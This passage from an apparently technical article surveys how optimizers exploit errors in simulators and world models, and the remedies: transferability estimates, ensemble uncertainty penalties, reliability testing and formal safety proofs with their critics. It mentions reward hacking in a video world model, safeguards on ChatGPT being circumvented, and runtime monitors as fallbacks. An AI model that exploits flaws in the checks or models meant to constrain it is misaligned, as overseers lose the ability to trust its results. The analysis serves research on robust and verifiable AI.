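Here the xᵢ are the tested controllers, and dᵢ measures how much the simulated behavior of x differs from that of xᵢ. Mouret and colleagues described a behavior by the distance covered, average body height and final heading in the simulator. Suppose the robot has tried a slow walk with a mismatch of 10 and a hopping gait with a mismatch of 90. A new gait at distance 1 from the walk and 3 from the hop has an estimated mismatch of (10 + 90/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 18.

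Evolution then treats a low estimated mismatch as a second objective beside the simulated score. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux added a third, novelty, which rewards a controller for behaving unlike the others and so keeps the population varied. The algorithm keeps the objectives separate and favors controllers that no other controller beats on all of them, so the survivors range from fast gaits that probably won't transfer to slower ones that probably will. In the four-legged experiment, the program ran one more controller on the robot every 20 generations, choosing the one that differed most from the rest of the population, and updated its estimates. At the end, it selected the fastest gait whose estimated mismatch was within a limit the researchers had set.

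Even when the goal is a high real score, the mismatch between simulation and reality can be easier to predict than the score itself. Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting real scores from a handful of trials amounts to learning the physics of a walking robot from those trials. The mismatch can follow a much simpler rule. In many simulators, for example, robots jump unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a height limit is enough to identify those gaits.

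### Ten runs out of ten

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested the approach on a version of Jakobi's T-maze, in which an e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, had to turn the correct way at a junction. Controllers evolved only in simulation scored an average of 1,696 mm there but 832 mm on the robot, and they solved the real maze in three of ten runs. The transferability approach succeeded in all ten runs, using about six robot trials in each. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand.

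The team also tried a noise-based method modeled on Jakobi's minimal simulations. Its controllers solved 83% of the simulated variants but succeeded on the robot in only three of ten runs. So a controller can pass most of a large set of simulated variants and still fail on the robot. The comparison is unfair to Jakobi, because the team had to rebuild his method from incomplete descriptions, and his own controller had made no errors in real mazes.

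For the four-legged robot, each run evaluated 40 gaits per generation for 200 generations in simulation and tested about ten gaits in reality. The chosen gaits covered nearly the same distance in both, and on the real robot they beat the gaits from every alternative method the team tried. One alternative skipped the simulator and evolved gaits directly on the robot with 20 trials. Another used the real trials to predict real scores, but it did not significantly improve on direct evolution.

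The approach did not find the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 mm, partly because of how it measures mismatch. The measure counts errors in both directions, so a gait that would do better on the robot than in simulation looks as untrustworthy as one that would do worse.

The same method can cope with undiagnosed damage. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, gave a six-legged robot a simulator of its own body, then removed legs, broke them or disabled motors. Gaits that relied on a damaged part performed differently on the robot than in the simulator, so the search learned to avoid them without identifying the damage. With 25 real tests and 20 minutes in total, the robot found substantially better gaits than it did with three other learning methods.

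### Tuning the winner on the robot

A simpler approach is to evolve robots in simulation first, then use the real trials to continue evolution on the physical robot. *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior* (Buckingham and Bongard, 2017) reviews several successes of this kind. In one, Jordan Pollack and colleagues evolved robots' bodies and controllers together in simulation, built the successful ones, and let their controllers evolve further on the physical machines.

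Mouret and colleagues tested this too, giving the gaits that won in simulation ten steps of local search on the real robot. Tuning improved them significantly, but they remained much worse than those from the transferability approach. The team's maps suggest this was because some of the best simulated gaits lay in a large region where every nearby gait did badly in reality, so small adjustments could not reach a good one. Tuning can help a controller that is slightly off, but it is a poor remedy for one that won because of a simulator error, since that controller may have nothing worth keeping.

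More trials would help, but they are slow. Buckingham and Bongard mention a run on Sony's robot dog AIBO in which 500 evaluations took about 25 hours. They propose a chain of increasingly accurate simulators with the physical robot at the end, so that quick tests remove the worst candidates first. They built only the first two simulators in the chain. For the same amount of computation, robots that started in the crude simulator did better in the accurate one, but only when the task was hard enough and the robots' bodies could evolve along with their controllers.

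### Choosing tests on which models disagree

Real trials can also be used to correct the simulator, and some are far more informative than others. Suppose a robot has two candidate models of its body, one with an intact right leg and one with a shortened one. If the robot lifts its left leg, both models predict the same tilt, so the trial cannot distinguish them. If it puts its weight on the right leg, one model predicts no tilt and the other predicts 15 degrees, so a single trial can show which model is more accurate.

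Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, built a four-legged robot on this principle. It started with no information about how its eight limb segments were connected. After one random movement, it generated 15 candidate models of its own body that fitted the readings from its tilt sensors. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, performed it, and revised the models to fit all the data so far. After 16 such movements, it evolved a walking gait in the most accurate model. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process and found a new gait.

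Bongard told Scientific American that robots should use few physical tests because a damaged planetary rover that tried hundreds of thousands of movements might "damage itself further or fall off a cliff."

The team ran 30 experiments with movements chosen for disagreement and 30 with each of two methods that chose movements at random. Each experiment used 16 real movements and a similar amount of computing. Choosing for disagreement found the correct body layout more often and produced more accurate models on average. Bongard (2009) lists uses of the same idea outside robotics, including identifying gene networks and locating damage in truss structures.

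Disagreement is also a weak warning that the models may be wrong. Across the 30 experiments, the rank correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.425. Models can agree because they are all correct or because they share a mistake. Every candidate body in this experiment was a flat arrangement of eight limb segments. If the real robot had differed in a way that no such arrangement could express, a movement exposing the difference might have caused no disagreement, so the program might never have tried it.

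Koos and colleagues also object that the robot may spend its trials improving parts of the model that do not matter for walking, and that nothing stops evolution from exploiting the remaining errors when it searches the finished model in the second stage. The 2006 results only partly fit this concern. When the researchers ran 30 evolved gaits on the robot, it clearly tended to move forward, but the distances differed from the predictions. They blamed the differences on friction and on symmetrical postures from which the robot could tip either way.

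Disagreement between simulators can also constrain the search itself. Buckingham and Bongard describe an experiment that evolved walking robots to succeed in two simulators that approximate physics differently. A gait that depended on an error in one would probably fail in the other. The experiment did not test the gaits on a real robot.

### Retraining on the new policy's mistakes

A learned world model can be corrected by training it on new recordings, though it has no list of body parts to edit. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected those recordings using the policy they had just trained in the model. They tested a real robot arm on two tasks, putting a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan. They fitted a video world model to fewer than 100 recordings per task, trained the policy in it by reinforcement learning, ran the improved policy on the real robot,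 and added those runs to the recordings before repeating the cycle.

| Policy | Cup on plate | Cube into dustpan |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After first round in the model | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| After second round | 50.0% | 53.3% |

In the cube task, the first-round policy tended to move the gripper in front of the cube because the world model predicted the results of that movement badly. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. It is model exploitation, because the error was in the predicted consequences, and it is one of the clearer cases reported for a video model. The new recordings showed what actually happened after that movement, and a policy trained in the corrected model pushed more precisely.

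Both the world model and the policy restarted from their earlier versions in the second round, so extra policy training does not explain the gain. The added data presumably does, but Liu and colleagues did not compare it with an equal number of new recordings from the original policy, so it is unclear how much it mattered which policy made the recordings. They report 30 physical trials per task for the first two rows. With so few trials, the 13-point gain in the second round could be due to chance. The evidence for a gain over both rounds is much stronger.

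They also found that the many near misses in the recordings, such as a gripper closing just beside the cup, were especially valuable. Without them, the generated video showed the correct outcome of real tasks only 54% of the time, down from 90%.

### Dividing a data budget

Real data for a world model can serve two purposes. It can record what happened after an action, or it can record how good the result was, which may require an expert's judgment. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, ask how to divide a budget between them. They bound the error in a policy's predicted total reward by a weighted sum of the model's worst prediction error, ε_dyn, and its worst reward error, ε_rew. They assume that each falls as a power of the number of samples N, with exponents α for predictions and β for rewards. The best division is the one where the last dollar spent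 on either kind of data lowers the bound by the same amount:

N_dyn / N_rew = (α/β) · M · (c_rew/c_dyn) · (ε_dyn/ε_rew)

The c terms are the costs per sample, and the errors are those that remain under the best split between data about consequences and data about rewards. M is how much more a unit of prediction error matters than a unit of reward error. M grows with the horizon, so longer tasks need more data about consequences and relatively less about rewards.

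In a small artificial environment, Timor and colleagues measured α as 0.11 and β as 0.96. At those rates, halving the prediction error takes about 550 times as much data, while halving the reward error takes about twice as much. The exponents would differ for a real robot, but if its prediction errors fall anywhere near that slowly, a few hundred extra trials will hardly improve the model overall. It would then be better to use those trials to test the particular situations that a policy relies on.

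The formula predicts which way the ratio should move more reliably than it predicts the ratio's value. Timor and colleagues had to assume limits on how sharply the model's outputs can change, and with those limits the formula typically overstated the best ratio about 2,000-fold on a set of simple control problems.

They also consider whether to spend a fixed budget on many rough reward labels or a few careful ones. If the label errors are random and average zero, their harm is proportional to the price of a label times the variance of its error. If paying twice as much per label cuts the variance to a quarter, this product halves, so the careful labels are worth buying. If it cuts the variance only to three quarters, the product rises by half, and the money is better spent on more rollouts with rough labels.

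More labels do not remove a consistent bias, such as a judge's habit of counting near misses as successes.

### Exploiting the mismatch estimate

The transferability approach estimates mismatch with a model built from very little data, and evolution optimizes against that model too. An inverse-distance estimate always lies between the smallest and largest mismatches measured so far. Suppose the first five gaits tested on the robot are all ordinary walks with mismatches between 10 and 20. A gait that bounces because of a fault in the contact physics then gets an estimate of about 15, however different it is from those walks, and it spreads because its simulated score is excellent.

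Testing the most unusual member of the population is a sensible defense, because the bouncing gait will probably be tested in the real world soon. This defense fails when the exploit looks normal. If two gaits cover the same distance at the same height and heading, the program gives them the same estimate, even if one depends on feet slipping in a way real feet don't. The ten successes in the T-maze suggest that such cases were uncommon there, but a larger search over more complicated behavior would have more chances to find one.

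One improvement is to record how uncertain each estimate is. Buckingham and Bongard describe a method by Antoine Cully and colleagues that starts with a simulated map of promising behaviors and gives each behavior's predicted score low confidence until the robot has tried that behavior. The program then chooses trials by weighing the expected score against the uncertainty. Such a rule would treat the bouncing gait as untested rather than fairly safe.

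The same difficulty arises when developers check a learned model by comparing its predictions with real trials of existing policies. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a simulator error.

### How much a clean record proves

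Whatever method produced a policy, someone has to decide whether it is reliable enough to use. A policy that succeeds with probability p passes n independent trials in a row with probability pⁿ. Solving pⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the 95% lower confidence bound on the policy's reliability after n successes and no failures.

| Trials without a failure | Reliability supported |
|---|---|
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
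| 30 | 90% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a policy that fails a quarter of the time. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show 99% reliability from 299 to 473. The ten successes in the T-maze came from ten separate runs, each with its own controller. They suggest that the method usually produces a working controller, but they give little information about how often any one of those controllers would fail.

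These figures assume that nobody used the trials to choose the policy. A policy that succeeds 74% of the time has a 5% chance of passing ten trials in a row. If developers test twenty such policies, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and its results would look the same as a good policy's. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each candidate would have to pass 20 trials in a row. Alternatively, developers can choose a policy first and then judge it on fresh trials, which means reserving some trials until the search is over.

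The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip, without a simulator, yet it came to depend on that chip and the laboratory where he tested it. The test bench was in effect a model of everywhere the circuit might be used, and evolution exploited the model's errors. The circuit would have kept passing tests on the same bench, but a single trial on a second chip could have exposed the problem.

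Developers likewise learn more from a robot's trials when they spread them over several machines, floors and days than when they repeat them in one room. The table covers only the mix of conditions from which the trials came, so it gives no assurance about a condition that the developers left out, whether they did not think of it or considered it too dangerous to stage.

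## Does it help to hold the optimizer back?

Another group of remedies leaves the model unchanged and restricts the optimizer. The optimizer may have to build policies from approved parts, look only a few steps ahead, or avoid situations where the model seems unreliable. Such limits often improve real-world performance, sometimes by a wide margin. But they also rule out some good policies, and limits based on the model's estimated uncertainty miss errors where that estimate is low.

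### Building controllers from ready-made parts

The most direct evidence from real robots comes from a swarm experiment at IRIDIA, a laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Ken Hasselmann and colleagues used 20 e-puck robots in a walled arena of 4.91 m². The swarm had five missions, including gathering on a black patch, traveling between food and a nest, and passing through a gate in the right direction.

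Nine of the design methods used neuro-evolution, evolving neural networks to turn sensor readings into wheel speeds. Another method, Chocolate, had less freedom. It could only combine six hand-written behaviors, such as stopping or moving toward a light, with six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black floor, and tune their settings. Each method designed ten controllers per mission and could use up to 200,000 simulation runs for each one. All the methods used the same simulator, with added noise and random starting conditions.

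In simulation, the neural networks did about as well as Chocolate's controllers, and sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine neuro-evolutionary methods did significantly worse than Chocolate and at best slightly better than robots that wandered randomly. The more advanced evolutionary algorithms had no relevant advantage over the simplest one in simulation or in reality.

The random wanderers scored about the same in simulation as in reality, so the simulator was fairly accurate for a behavior that no search had selected. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the evolved networks had come to depend on features found only in the simulator. This is consistent with model exploitation, but the wanderers are an imperfect control because the simulator was least accurate where robots crowded together, and most missions required crowding.

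The team credits Chocolate's success to its small range of possible controllers. However, people wrote its behaviors in advance, and their knowledge of what works on an e-puck may also have helped. To separate the two explanations, researchers could restrict the search just as tightly but give it badly chosen parts. The restriction also means that Chocolate can't perform a mission that needs a behavior outside its six.

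### Looking only a few steps ahead

A designer can always limit how long a policy runs inside the model, even when it is hard to write a list of parts for the task. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) described a procedure for this that several later methods adopted. The program picks a state at random from its record of real experience, runs the current policy in the model for k steps from there, and trains on the result. It repeats this many times, replacing a few long rollouts with many short ones. Errors have little time to build up because each rollout is short and starts from a real state.

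Their theory shows how the best length depends on the model. Let ε_m be the model's error per step under the new policy, and let ε_π measure how much that policy's actions differ from those of the policy that collected the data. The predicted total reward can then exceed the real one by at most

2r · [ γᵏ · ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k · ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

Here r is the largest possible reward for one step and γ is the discount factor. The first term shrinks as rollouts get longer, because the prediction depends less on where the old policy went. The second term grows with every step inside the model. For γ = 0.99, the limit is lowest at about 11 steps if ε_m is 90% of ε_π, and at about 70 steps if it is 50%. If ε_m is at least as large as ε_π, the best length is zero, which means not using the model.

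An earlier version of the formula always gave zero, because it assumed that the model's error grows by twice the change in policy. Janner and colleagues then measured this growth and found that the error grows more slowly as the model gets more data. The safe-horizon formula uses the model's worst error anywhere, whereas this one uses its average error in the situations the new policy reaches, which is usually much smaller.

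On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the best results came from rollouts that lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the method learned as much from 300,000 real steps as a standard model-free method did from 3 million.

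Janner and colleagues also checked whether policies exploited the model. For the hopping robot, predicted and real rewards agreed closely, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real reward. They concluded that combining short rollouts with several models was enough to prevent exploitation. But their program kept collecting real experience, which would have corrected many of the errors a policy had begun to rely on.

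The planner in *Dream-MPC* showed little sign of exploitation on the pendulum task, even though it used no penalty for uncertainty. The paper credits the short horizon of 15 steps and constant replanning, but the limited search may also have helped. For each decision, the planner improved five candidate plans once each, which took 75 evaluations of the model, while an older planner in the same comparison used 120,000. The test did not separate the effect of the short horizon from that of the limited search.

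### Staying where the models agree

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recordings, so no new experience corrects its model. Most methods for this setting use an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. The models have to make similar predictions where data is plentiful in order to fit it, but their predictions can differ elsewhere, so disagreement can mark places where the data doesn't support them well. Bongard's self-modeling robot looked for disagreement to choose its next test, whereas an offline method steers the policy away from it.

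Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a familiar route has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, and a new route has a predicted reward of 14 and an uncertainty of 6. With λ = 1, the familiar route scores 9 and the new route scores 8, so the optimizer chooses the familiar one. This is a good choice if the new route is really worth 7, but it gives up a lot of reward if the new route is really worth 14.

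If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, the penalized reward in the model is a lower limit on the real reward. The learned policy can then fall short of any other policy by at most twice the other policy's penalty. It is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that stays near the recordings, but it may do much worse than one that goes far from them. In practice nobody knows a valid u. Yu and colleagues used the largest noise level that any model in the ensemble predicted, and said that this choice has no theoretical guarantee.

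*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard limit instead. It trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated robot enters a permanent HALT state with a large negative reward, so the optimizer learns to avoid states where the models disagree. Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty is more flexible, because a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

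The table gives scores for the hopping robot, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The third column gives scores for the short-rollout method of Janner and colleagues, run without new real data.

| Source of the recordings | Copying the recordings | Short rollouts, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
| Half-trained policy | 29.0 | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
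| Training history of a policy | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Expert mixed with weaker policies | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |

The penalty raised the score in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and recordings that Yu and colleagues tested. In the remaining one, the last row, it lowered the score, and copying the recordings worked far better. MOReL did well there, so caution in itself doesn't rule out a good result. Halting isn't always better than a penalty, though. On a simulated two-legged runner, MOPO scored higher than MOReL with all four kinds of recording. The two methods also train their policies differently, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the safeguard.

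A penalty can even help a policy outperform the recordings it was trained on. In another test, Yu and colleagues used recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead to train it to run at a 30-degree angle. The best recorded run would have scored 2,312 points on the new task. The policy trained with the penalty scored 2,531, and the one trained without it scored 14.

Kidambi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the safeguard prevents exploitation. Without it, real performance on three of four robots could drop sharply after a few hundred rounds of optimization, even though the policies had been doing well. With the safeguard, performance rose almost steadily, and the predicted reward never went far above the real one. All these offline experiments used a physics simulator in place of reality, so they don't show how well the methods would work on a physical robot.

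### Planning for the worst model

A designer can also choose the policy whose lowest predicted reward across the ensemble is highest. Suppose three models predict rewards of 10, 9 and 2 for a shortcut, and 6, 6 and 5 for a longer route. Under this rule the designer would choose the longer route, because its lowest predicted reward is 5 rather than 2, even though the shortcut has the higher average, 7 against about 5.7.

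Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a game between two players. One learns a policy that maximizes reward. The other sees each action and picks which of three models predicts the next state, in order to minimize the reward. On small tasks such as balancing a pole, the resulting policies did better than policies trained as if the learned model were correct. The second player can switch models at every step, so it can combine their worst predictions into a future that no single model would predict. This makes the policy more cautious than comparing three complete forecasts would.

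### What newer methods have kept

The basic safeguards are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, says that offline methods with learned models often use pessimism or uncertainty penalties. *MOBODY* (2025) trains seven models and subtracts a penalty much as MOPO does. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops rollouts in untrusted regions, as MOReL does, but without MOReL's large negative reward. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets researchers combine components from several such methods in one program.

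Other work has found problems with the penalties. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that a penalty based on a poor estimate of uncertainty often makes policies worse. Outside the offline setting, *Dream-MPC* tested a penalty on an existing planner, TD-MPC2, based on disagreement among the planner's estimates of future reward. The average score fell on all three sets of tasks. On one set it fell from 761 to 166, almost entirely because of a single reaching task. For a related planner, the same penalty raised the average on two of the three sets.

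More fundamentally, the penalties may not work for the reason their designers gave. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned models in several of these methods with the true dynamics. That left no model errors to exploit or penalize, yet the methods failed completely on most tasks. Some failures in offline learning must therefore come from something other than errors in the model.

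Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, point out that when a rollout ends, the program has to add an estimate of all the reward that would have followed. This estimate is learned, and it is often too high for unfamiliar actions. After H steps it has weight γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, that is 95% after 5 steps but less than 1% after 500. Shortening the rollouts thus reduces error from the world model but makes the policy depend more on the reward estimate, which the optimizer can also exploit.

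Ni and colleagues therefore removed the penalties and let rollouts run for 64 to 512 steps in most cases. They still started rollouts from recorded states, as Janner and colleagues had, and stopped a rollout when the models disagreed too much. Across 33 sets of recordings, the method did about as well as the leading cautious methods and achieved the best results yet on seven of them. Versions with short rollouts failed because they badly overestimated future reward. The success of short rollouts in 2019 therefore does not support a general rule that shorter rollouts are safer.

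### When every model makes the same mistake

An ensemble can reveal only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each member's error has a variance of 1, and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance between the members then averages 1 − ρ, however many members there are. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation between their predictions is about 0.45, less than half the typical error, and at 0.99 it is 0.1.

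Models that learn from the same recordings are likely to share errors, and even separately built models can too. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined a combination of American COVID-19 forecasts. The combination's error was 66% of the error from assuming that the latest figure would not change, hardly better than the best single model's 67%.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) measured the effect in an ensemble of world models that predicted the motion of a block. When the actions were unlike those in the training data, the average error in the block's position after ten steps rose from 38 to 99 pixels, a factor of 2.6. Disagreement among the models rose by a factor of only 1.2, and by step 50 it was lower than for familiar actions. Counting the steps since the start of a rollout ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

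The paper also tested what happens when an unobserved force shoves the block. Comparing the block's predicted and actual positions flagged 85% of rollouts with a strong shove, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Disagreement between the models flagged 6%, little better than chance. It could hardly have done better, because the shove had not yet appeared in the models' input. But comparing positions requires observing the real block, which a policy training inside the model can't do.

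Research on language models has reached similar conclusions. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied models that simulate people's answers and found that disagreement was a good guide to which estimates were wrong. Sending the most disputed estimates to humans reduced the errors among the rest, but about half of those remaining were still unresolved at every threshold. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that when shared errors are consistent with one another, they leave no contradiction to detect, so upper limits on error based on agreement no longer hold.

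Optimization makes this weakness more serious. Suppose the models greatly overrate eleven policies out of a million, and disagree about ten of them. A penalty on disagreement removes those ten, and a thorough search then returns the eleventh. Judging each policy by the lowest score any model gives it doesn't help either, because all the models score the eleventh highly. A penalty that works well on typical policies may therefore fail on the one the search selects.

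### When caution is worth the loss

Ni and colleagues use a simple gambling problem to show how penalizing uncertainty can make a player miss the better option. The player has 100 pulls and two levers. The first lever pays one point half the time, and all the recorded data come from it. The models make similar predictions for this lever, but their predictions for the second vary, with an estimated uncertainty about ten times as large. With a strong enough penalty, the player always pulls the first lever, whatever the second one pays. Ni and colleagues instead train a policy across all the models, and it learns to try the second lever briefly before settling on the better one.

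Suppose such a player tries the second lever ten times. If it gives a point 90% of the time, the player gets about 90 points, compared with 50 for the cautious player. If it gives a point 10% of the time, the player gets about 46. Caution saves at most 4 points and can lose 40, so it makes sense only if the second lever is very unlikely to be better.

Caution sacrifices less reward when the recordings already contain good behavior. MOReL's four-legged robot scored 3,663 points with recordings from a half-trained policy, but 1,001 with the same amount of data from a random policy. Kidambi and colleagues prove that some of this loss is unavoidable, because in the worst case any method that learns only from recordings must lose reward in proportion to how often the best policy reaches situations missing from them. Ni and colleagues found that their less cautious method did best with poor recordings,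 or with mediocre ones that covered a moderate range of situations.

Holding the optimizer back also makes more sense when a mistake can't be undone. If each pull of the second lever had a 1% chance of wrecking the machine and losing the player 1,000 points, the ten trial pulls alone would lose about 96 points on average, more than the 40 the player could hope to gain. It would then be sensible to give up the better lever. But the recordings contain no pulls of that lever, so the designer would have to learn about the risk elsewhere.

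## What does a safety proof about a world model guarantee?

A safety proof guarantees that an AI system will behave acceptably in every situation its world model allows for. It gives no assurance about situations the model leaves out. Some researchers want such proofs for systems whose mistakes people could not undo, because good test results may not be enough evidence of safety in those cases. Unlike randomization, real tests and restraint, a proof holds however hard an optimizer searches, provided the model covers everything that can really happen.

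### Model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* describes what could follow from the AI's actions. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, for example that a vehicle never hits anyone. A *verifier* checks whether a proposed action or policy meets the specification according to the model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. The AI that makes the proposals can be a neural network nobody understands, because the verifier examines its proposals rather than its inner workings.

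They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Tests with domain randomization are at level 3, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer knows how much of the range of situations the check has covered. The paper ranks world models on a separate scale from 0 to 5. A learned black-box simulator, such as a video model of a robot, is at level 1. At level 3, experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it agrees with the laws of physics. A strong verifier can't make up for a weak model, because even a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator establishes only what would happen in the simulator.

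To state the guarantee exactly, let M be the set of all the ways the world could behave according to the model. It is a set because the designers may not know every probability. For a policy π, the verifier shows that

P_T(harm | π) ≤ p for every T in M

The real probability of harm is then also at most p, provided that M contains the real world's behavior, T*. The verifier does not check this condition. The formal definition in the paper's appendix has a policy, a model, a specification and a verifier, but no term for reality. The informal definition does require the model to include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen.

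### A valid proof and a failed stop

Suppose a delivery vehicle must always be able to stop within 10 meters. Its world model consists of the braking equation d = v²/(2μg) and the assumption that the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.5. A planner looks for the highest speed the verifier will approve, which is

v = √(2 · 0.5 · 9.81 · 10) ≈ 9.9 m/s

The proof is short and correct. More friction shortens the stopping distance, so at 9.9 m/s the vehicle stops within 10 meters on every surface the model allows.

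The vehicle then brakes on a patch where the friction coefficient is 0.3. It needs 16.7 meters to stop, and it is still moving at 6.3 m/s when it passes the 10-meter mark. The proof is still valid because it did not cover surfaces with this little friction.

Any speed up to 7.7 m/s would have been safe on that patch, and those speeds make up 77% of the range the verifier approves. A driver who chose an approved speed for a reason other than going as fast as possible would probably have stopped in time. The planner chose the one speed with no margin, at which even a friction of 0.49 makes the vehicle overshoot. The verifier removes plans that fail in the model, but when the objective rewards speed, the search picks the remaining plan that is closest to failing. This is model exploitation in the strict sense, since the planner would not have chosen 9.9 m/s if the model had allowed for a friction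 of 0.3.

Designers can build in a margin by assuming less friction than they expect, though this makes the vehicle slower. The planner still produces plans at the limit of the assumed friction, but its search can't use up the margin to gain speed, because the margin is the difference between the friction in the model and the friction on the real road.

The equation also has no term for slope. On a 5% downhill slope with friction of exactly 0.5, a vehicle traveling at 9.9 m/s needs 11.1 meters to stop.

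### Does the proof only move the problem?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a proof about a physical system is a proof about an approximation of it. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of its landing computer for bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

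He expects the dangers people fear most from AI to be even harder, because they involve human bodies and minds. Even perfect equations would require detailed measurements of the starting conditions. And a proof that a DNA synthesizer design is safe doesn't show that the actual machine matches the design.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Whoever presents the proof still has to convince others that the world model matches the world, so he says of the problem that "you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

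The proof does move the problem, but that can be useful. In the braking example, it replaces the question of whether the vehicle will stop in time with narrower questions about friction, slope and brakes, which engineers can answer by measurement. This helps much less when nobody can list the narrower questions, as with the effects of a conversation on a person.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true of the assumption about friction, which anyone can read and challenge. But the braking equation also contains an unstated assumption that the road is level.

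They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to build a good model of it. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the AI needs accurate predictions for only one plan, while the verifier needs them for every plan the AI might propose.

### A model that allows for too much

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied to these critics that a model can be inexact as long as it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything the real system can do and perhaps more. Anything true of all the behavior such a model allows is also true of the real system. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature.

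Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviors and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This makes the system more cautious. A vehicle traveling at 9.9 m/s takes about two seconds to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.5. If the model allows a pedestrian to run at 3 m/s in any direction, the vehicle has to slow down whenever someone ahead is within about 6 meters of its path, even if that person is sitting on a bench. Critics doubt that anyone can build a sound model of a complex setting that still lets the system do anything useful.

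Dickson says that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body over years. Ammann answers that ruling out infection only requires checking whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell, comparing one pair of proteins at a time. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but a sound overapproximation is allowed to reject safe cases as long as it never accepts a harmful one.

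However, Dickson had pointed out that a DNA sequence can also cause harm without infecting anyone, for example if someone inserts it into a cell with gene-editing tools. Ammann's check might be sound for infection and still miss this kind of harm. An optimizer searching for harmful sequences that pass the check would tend to find ones that cause harm in ways the check doesn't cover.

As with Jakobi's minimal simulations, the designer has to know which parts of the model to leave open. A proof improves on his method by covering every case the model allows instead of a few trials. But Jakobi could find out whether he had missed something by running the controller on a small robot, where a failure did little harm. Developers can't check this way when a system's first failure would be a disaster.

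Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The paddle's soft rubber was the hardest thing to model, and an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error. The robot is good evidence that a policy can transfer from a simplified model, but a policy can transfer even if the model isn't sound, and mistakes in table tennis do little harm.

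Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and recommends it for areas that scientists already understand well, such as power grids and supply chains.

### Monitors, fallbacks and short horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues propose further protection in case the model is wrong, as does Ammann. A monitor compares what the system observes with what the model predicted, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the two disagree. The verifier can also approve the system for only a short period at a time.

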